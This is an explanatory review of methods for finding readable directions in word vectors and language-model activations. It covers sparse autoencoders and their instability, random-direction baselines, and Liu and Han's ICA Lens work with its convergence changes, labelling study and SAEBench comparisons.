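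1 / (2k − 1)

The cosines in the example are 0.5, so they meet the condition for k = 1, where the limit is 1, but not for k = 2, where the limit is 1/3.

The condition is very strict for large dictionaries. In any arrangement of 3,000 directions in 300 dimensions, some pair has a cosine of at least 0.055, so the condition can hold only for codes with at most nine nonzero coefficients. Faruqui's word2vec codes have about 240. They may still be close to unique in practice, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also assumes the dictionary is known, while sparse coding has to learn it.

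Some researchers who train sparse autoencoders on a language model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing text, had hoped to find a unique and complete list of indivisible features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) present two kinds of evidence against this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. By stitching together autoencoders of different sizes, they show that the lists are incomplete. They also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and found that feature directions from a large autoencoder are often combinations of those from a smaller one.

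The direction A₂ illustrates the second result. A dictionary with two entries, A₁ and A₃, can represent A₂ as their sum, while one with three entries can list A₂ separately. For words, a small dictionary might describe "Ferrari" as a combination of cars and Italy, as ICA does, and a larger one might have a direction for Italian sports cars, and neither description would be wrong. Leask and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders may still be useful, and suggest choosing their size to suit the task.

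The number of active units also affects how many features an autoencoder recovers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a synthetic experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 known features. An autoencoder that kept the 20 largest activations recovered 98.4 percent of the features, while one that kept 50 recovered 23.4 percent.

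Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a related problem in GPT-2. They measured how often units active for a text stayed active for its paraphrase. When they raised the number of units kept from 32 to 128, this share fell from 64.5 to 49.7 percent for rarely active units, while reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference. Rarely active units often rank barely high enough to be kept, so a small change in wording can push them out. Adding a training term that keeps such units ranked above competing ones raised the share by 8.8 points with little effect on reconstruction, so the instability is at least partly due to the training method.

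### Comparison with random directions

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has found anything real. In 300 dimensions, a combination of 240 random directions chosen without regard to the word can account for 80 percent of the squared length of its vector on average. Choosing the best 240 of 3,000 random directions for each word would account for more. Reconstruction error should therefore be compared with a random baseline, which neither Faruqui and colleagues nor Subramanian and colleagues report.

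Researchers have begun to run such comparisons on language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders against versions with random components. Huang and colleagues cite it among the evidence that low reconstruction error can make the units look better than they are. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe experiments by Heap and colleagues on language models with randomised parameters. In several settings, the autoencoders scored about as well on these models as on trained ones, so those scores can't show that a unit reflects something the model learned.

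Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend separate tests for whether a unit is readable, whether it is part of the model's computation, and whether it is useful for a task. A unit can have a clear meaning without being part of the computation, and it can be useful for a task even if its description is wrong. To test readability, they recommend checking whether a unit's description predicts its activation on new examples, including ones chosen to be difficult.

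Word vectors have an advantage here because their original axes are already nearly random directions, so SPINE's large lead over those axes in the intrusion test is good evidence that its units are more readable than arbitrary directions. A stricter control would keep SPINE's network but fix its directions at random, since the network's sparsity might make even random directions somewhat easier to read.

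### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts don't correspond to single directions. Two axes can describe Karkada and colleagues' circle of months exactly, but a sparse code may divide the circle up instead.

Suppose a dictionary has four directions for the whole circle of months, and each month may use only one of them, with a positive coefficient. Reconstruction error is lowest when the directions point at every third month. These could be January, April, July and October, or February, May, August and November, or March, June, September and December. All three dictionaries have the same error, so two training runs on identical vectors could return entirely different directions.

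Bhalla and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to defend sparse autoencoders. They argue that dictionaries can differ between runs because there are several equally valid ways to cover the same curve. This is a plausible explanation of the instability, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the individual units are unique.

They trained autoencoders with 512 units on 128-dimensional artificial data built from known curved shapes. Small groups of units captured whole shapes best when about four units were active per data point. With fewer active units, each shape was split across unrelated units, and with more, many redundant units covered the same parts. In real language models, they found a mixture of these outcomes, which they call dilution.

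Bhalla and colleagues therefore propose looking for groups of units instead of reading each one separately. Their method fits a statistical model of which units tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. On the artificial data, the groups matched the original shapes. Grouping units only by how similar their directions are isn't reliable, because units that cover opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues consider their method unreliable for real models, where many units respond to more than one concept, but they know of no better option.

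## Independent component analysis on language-model activations

Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding readable directions in language models. ICA has been used much less, and it mostly did worse than sparse autoencoders in a 2023 comparison. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that the problem was the standard ICA programs rather than the method itself. They fitted ICA to activations from three small language models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and compared the results with published sparse autoencoders.

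### What changes in a language model

Each layer of a language model updates every token's vector, which is called the residual stream. After the first layer, this vector depends on the preceding text as well as the token, so researchers read an axis by looking at the token occurrences with the highest coordinates on it in a collection of texts. An axis can therefore reflect something that no single word expresses, such as being inside an if-clause.

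The vectors also contain extreme values. Liu and Han cite earlier studies that found unusually large values in a few coordinates and enormous activations for a few tokens.

A language model's architecture and the Adam optimiser can both give the original axes a special role. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mention earlier evidence that language models store some information along the original axes of the residual stream, with Adam as the suspected cause. In their own tests, these axes were no easier to interpret than random directions.

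*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, raises two doubts about ICA that also apply to word vectors: there are probably more features than dimensions, and the features may not be independent. But the dependent axes Oyama and colleagues found in SGNS vectors still had clear themes.

### The 2023 comparison

Cunningham and colleagues tested directions in Pythia-70M, a small model with 512 dimensions. GPT-4 read five passages in which a direction had high values and described what they had in common. GPT-3.5 then used this description to predict the direction's values in ten other passages, five with high values and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values, averaged over 150 directions per method.

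In the early layers, sparse autoencoders scored much higher than ICA, PCA, the original axes and random directions. ICA was the best of these alternatives and was about as good as the autoencoders in layer 4. In the last layer, the autoencoders had hardly any advantage.

Cunningham and colleagues also gave ICA less data than the autoencoders, about 4 million activations compared with 5 to 50 million, because it converged so slowly. One of the researchers explains in the discussion under *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, a forum post about the paper, that they found no working version of ICA for graphics processors. The researcher wasn't sure that more data would help much, since ICA can't return more directions than the activations have dimensions and so has no room for rare features, but invited others to try.

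Cunningham and colleagues also found that directions with higher kurtosis were slightly easier to describe, with a correlation of 0.15 in their table and 0.24 in their text. The finding fits the reasoning behind ICA, and they use it to explain why ICA did best among the alternatives.

### Three changes to FastICA

Liu and Han collected one million activations per layer from random positions in a sample of the Pile, a large text dataset. They used FastICA with the log cosh contrast and changed the surrounding procedure in three ways.

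They divide each activation by its length before centring and whitening, to limit the influence of extreme tokens. Suppose a thousand activations have a variance of 1 along some direction, and one more has a coordinate of 100. That activation raises the variance to about 11, and whitening then shrinks the others by a factor of 3.3 along that direction. No single activation can have this effect if they all have length 1.

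Liu and Han also relax FastICA's stopping rule. The algorithm normally counts as finished when no component has turned by more than about a degree in the last iteration, so a few components that keep moving can prevent a whole layer from meeting the rule. If a layer fails the strict rule, Liu and Han accept it as long as 95 percent of its components have settled, and mark the rest as unstable. For GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions, that allows up to 38 unstable components per layer.

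If a layer fails this test too, they halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16. The standard way to reduce the number of components is to keep only the principal directions with the most variance, which would probably lose narrow themes first.

These are the numbers of GPT-2 layers, out of 12, that passed with one million activations:

| Stopping rule | Original activations | Normalised activations |
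|---|---|---|
| All components settled | 2 | 8 |
| All settled, or at least 95 percent | 6 | 10 |

The total number of iterations fell from 3,492 to 2,741. The number of layers that passed rose from 2 to 10, mostly because of normalisation, though the last two layers passed only because the rule was looser. The benefit of normalisation also depends on the sample. With 100,000 activations, seven layers passed the strict rule with or without normalisation.

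Convergence means only that the search has stopped moving. Nine layers passed the strict rule with just 1,000 normalised activations, one more than with a million. Those fits are unlikely to be meaningful, because with so few points in 768 dimensions, ICA can find directions that single out individual points.

Normalisation also has a theoretical drawback, because ICA may no longer find the same axes after a linear distortion. For example, stretching the first axis threefold and then normalising leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) where they were but moves (0.71, 0.71) to (0.95, 0.32). No linear transformation can keep the first two points fixed while moving the third, so whitening can't undo the change.

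A later release, *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2*, has all 768 components for each of the 12 layers, fitted to 5.5 million tokens. It lists 20 iterations per layer, compared with an average of about 230 in the paper, and doesn't report whether the components converged. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that longer runs gave more readable axes for word vectors, so 20 may be too few unless the newer program converges faster.

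### Token embeddings as word vectors

A language model first looks up a fixed vector for each token, regardless of context. These token embeddings are the closest match to SGNS vectors, since each token has exactly one and a researcher can again rank the whole vocabulary along an axis. Liu and Han ran ICA on the embeddings of all three models, with 50,257 tokens for GPT-2, 256,000 for Gemma and 248,320 for Qwen. They weighted all tokens equally, whereas Yamagiwa and colleagues gave frequent words more weight.

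For several familiar word pairs, they list the five components with the largest absolute coordinates. These are some of the themes in Qwen:

| Pair | Shared themes | Only among the first word's top five | Only among the second word's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| king, queen | royalty | letter K, word form | women, letter Q |
| father, mother | parents, children | men | women, birth and pregnancy |
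| actor, actress | acting, film | action, activity | women |

The combinations resemble those in word vectors, where "ferrari" is roughly cars plus Italian. They differ from the model by Korchinski and colleagues, in which "king" and "queen" have opposite values on a single axis for sex. Here "queen" has a large coordinate on an axis for women, while "king" has no matching male axis among its top five. The analogy king − man + woman can still give the right value for "queen" on the women's axis, for example if "queen" and "woman" have a coordinate of 1 and "king" and "man" have 0. ICA components in SGNS vectors also usually have this shape, with a small group of words at one end and everything else near zero.

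The axes for first letters are less familiar. The strongest components of "bank" in GPT-2 include one for banks and mortgages, one for rooms and places, and one for the letter B. Learning spelling would do little to help SGNS, because it treats each word as a single symbol and only predicts which words occur nearby. A language model may represent first letters because they help it complete abbreviations and alphabetical lists.

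A random sample that Liu and Han labelled by hand also included five token-embedding components. Four had clear labels: "kick", "where", "sort" and smiling emojis. The fifth, from Gemma, had no recognisable theme and an excess kurtosis of only 0.2. The four themes are much narrower than [dishes] or [cars] in the SGNS vectors. Part of the reason may be that a language model's vocabulary contains several versions of the same word, such as "where" and "Where", which form a tight group. Gemma also has 2,304 dimensions, so ICA can divide its vocabulary more finely than it can with the 300 dimensions of the SGNS vectors.

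This is encouraging, but mostly a set of examples. Liu and Han chose the word pairs for their familiarity, and they didn't run an intruder test on the embeddings or compare the ICA axes with PCA axes or the original axes. The tests that Yamagiwa and colleagues used on SGNS vectors would work here with little change, and would be the most direct way to find out whether ICA's results on word vectors carry over.

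### How much context a component needs

In the later layers, a component may respond to a single token or to everything that came before it. To tell these cases apart, Liu and Han measure each component's "effective receptive field". They take the positions where the component is strongest, typically about 20, and rerun the model on only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 11. They record the length of the shortest text for which the component is again among the 15 strongest and has the same sign, and average these lengths over the positions. If 11 tokens aren't enough, the position counts as 11, so the averages understate how much context the broadest components depend on.

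A component for the word "after" needs one token, and one for the language of video games needs 3.2 on average. A component in Gemma that marks a reference back to one of two alternatives needs 8.6. Early layers contain mostly components that depend on a single token. Later layers contain more components that need context, although those with the longest contexts are often most common in the middle layers.

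Components with higher kurtosis tend to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. This could explain why Cunningham and colleagues found such directions easier to describe. A few examples are enough to show that a component responds to "after", but the cause of a broader component's response may lie many words back. The correlation also means that a search for extreme kurtosis may favour components that do little more than recognise a token.

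Context lets ICA separate some uses of a word that SGNS has to combine. Liu and Han wrote a paragraph in which "bank" occurs four times. In layer 10 of GPT-2, the strongest components for the first occurrence, where Maya stops at the bank, concern departments, investment and dollars. For a grassy bank by a river, they concern sitting, body movement and open areas. No component represents riverbanks specifically, and in layer 8 the finance component is still the third strongest for the grassy bank. The last "bank" in the paragraph is also a riverbank, but finance components are active there too, because the words that reveal its meaning come later and can't affect its activations.

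### Labelling a random sample

Liu and Han drew 50 stable components at random from each model and had experts label the end of each component that had the strongest example. The experts wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that shouldn't, and revised the label until it fitted. For example, the video-game component scored 21.5 on advice about when to start a fight and 0.2 on a sentence of the same form about leaving before dinner.

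| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | No clear label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 150 components, 142 received a label, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert tested those 127 labels on new sentences and found 121 supported and the other 6 partly supported. Many labels became more precise. For example, "scientific research, citation" was narrowed to the full stop after the title in a scientific reference.

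The test sentences make these labels more reliable than a theme someone reads into a list of words, because a wrong label can fail the test. But the second expert knew the first label and wrote the sentences to test it, so the two judgements aren't fully independent. Nobody labelled random directions, PCA axes or sparse autoencoder units in the same way, so there is no baseline for the 85 percent with high confidence.

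Heap and colleagues' results on randomised language models raise a further doubt, possibly more serious for ICA than for sparse autoencoders, about whether the components depend on training. In 65 of the 150 components, the main pattern was a word or its form, such as an initial letter. Even an untrained model gives every "after" the same starting vector, and a vector that recurs often enough creates a heavy tail in its direction. ICA would therefore probably find some of these token components in an untrained model, and running it on a model with random parameters would show how many.

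### Predicting topics and editing activations

Liu and Han also used two tests from SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. Sparse probing measures whether a few features are enough to recognise a topic, such as world news. It averages each feature over an article, picks the k features whose averages differ most between articles on the topic and other articles, and trains a linear classifier on those features alone. An autoencoder's units can't be negative, so to match them Liu and Han split each ICA component into its positive and negative ends, which gives at most 1,536 features for GPT-2.

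Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was about as accurate as the public sparse autoencoders and consistently better than PCA and ITDA, a form of sparse coding that needs less compute. On one layer of Gemma, ICA also did better than some smaller sparse autoencoders, so its advantage there doesn't come simply from having fewer features to choose from. Liu and Han show the accuracies only as curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

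The second test, targeted probe perturbation, first trains a classifier for each topic on the full activations. It then sets the N features most associated with one topic to zero, reconstructs the activations, and measures how much each classifier's performance changes. A good result is a large change for the chosen topic and small changes for the others.

ICA did better than the public sparse autoencoders at small and medium N, but the autoencoders caught up and sometimes overtook it at larger N. This is partly because the autoencoders have more features. At N = 500, the test removes about a third of GPT-2's ICA features but only about 3 percent of the units in a 16,000-unit autoencoder. The project page *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations* describes ICA as useful for small edits and "not a replacement" for large autoencoders.

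Counting features may also make ICA look better than it is at small N. In a sentence about Maya's visit to the bank, the ICA component for finance is active on "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while autoencoder units mostly peak on one or two tokens. Removing one ICA component can therefore remove more of the topic than removing one unit. Cunningham and colleagues also plotted the size of each edit when they compared autoencoders with PCA, and doing the same would help here. Liu and Han warn against relying on the perturbation test alone, because later work found it sensitive to its settings.

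### Overlap with sparse autoencoder directions

If ICA and sparse autoencoders find similar directions, that would be some evidence that the directions come from the activations and not from either method. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the autoencoder direction with the largest cosine, ignoring its sign. These are the results for the lowest, middle and highest cosines in the sample of 50 labelled components per model:

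| Model | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

Even a random direction has some similarity to the nearest of many others. In 768 dimensions, its cosine with the nearest of 30,000 other random directions, roughly the number in the GPT-2 autoencoder, is about 0.15. For Gemma, with 16,000 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.09. The lowest matches are therefore no better than chance, but the middle ones are far above it. Still, a cosine of 0.44 means that the two directions are 64 degrees apart, so a typical ICA component only partly resembles its nearest autoencoder unit.

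In the middle and highest examples, but not the lowest, the matching unit was active on the token where the ICA component was strongest. Some pairs also had different labels. Liu and Han call one Gemma component "female-centered narrative", while the public label for its closest autoencoder unit is about positive affirmations. In their test, the unit's activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's enthusiasm for books, travel and beauty. Making the subject male lowered it to 77, and changing the hobbies to cars, football and video games lowered it to about 41. This suggests that the public label is wrong, but the hobbies mattered more than the pronoun, so "female-centered" doesn't describe the unit completely either.

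The autoencoder directions also had clearly higher kurtosis than random ones. ICA directions had the highest kurtosis, but ICA selects directions whose values are far from normally distributed. The autoencoders' training objective doesn't include kurtosis, so their result is better evidence that heavy tails and useful features are associated.

### Embeddings of whole texts

Some language models return a single vector for a whole text, which search engines use to find similar documents. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* uses ICA to test whether 25 such models store simple differences between texts, such as language, along a few directions. To test for language, it fits 32 components to the vectors of sentences and their translations, then measures how far each pair differs on every component. If language has its own direction, most of the difference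 falls on one component. The difference peaked this way in one model with high translation scores, but not in a lower-scoring one.

Across models, the concentration of these differences had a rank correlation of 0.81 with benchmark scores on science questions and their answers. For frequently asked questions, the correlation was 0.76 in German but 0.29 in Bulgarian, and for documents and their summaries it was 0.18. ICA can therefore isolate a dominant contrast in some models, but this doesn't predict performance on every task. With more components, ICA gave no peak or failed to converge, which the researchers attribute to their small, uniform datasets of 80 to 5,000 pairs of texts. These results therefore don't contradict Liu and Han's fits to a million activations.

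### Whether the 2023 baseline was unfair

Liu and Han's results make it plausible that earlier work underestimated ICA, but they don't show why. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Cunningham and colleagues gave ICA about four times as many activations as Liu and Han did, from a model with fewer dimensions. Unreliable fitting could explain it, since only 2 of 12 GPT-2 layers passed without the changes. However, Liu and Han used different models and tests from Cunningham and colleagues. Running the improved ICA on Pythia-70M with the 2023 test would be the obvious way to find out, but nobody has published those scores.

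The practical argument for ICA is that it needs little data and compute. Liu and Han report that Gemma Scope, the public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, used 4 to 16 billion tokens per autoencoder, while their ICA used one million activations per layer. The gap can be much smaller, though. Cunningham and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders in under an hour on one graphics processor.

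ICA still returns at most one component per dimension, and the paper suggests versions that return more as future work. It also notes that it analyses what each layer contains and not what the layer changes. The largest models evaluated have about two billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Fits for a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen have since been released on Hugging Face, and the project page links to instructions for one layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, but neither comes with the kind of evaluation done for the smaller models.

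No independent replication seems to have appeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions the 2023 result alongside Liu and Han's but cites no third study that tests them against each other. Liu and Han have released their code, fitted components and annotations, so other researchers can check the labels without repeating the whole project.
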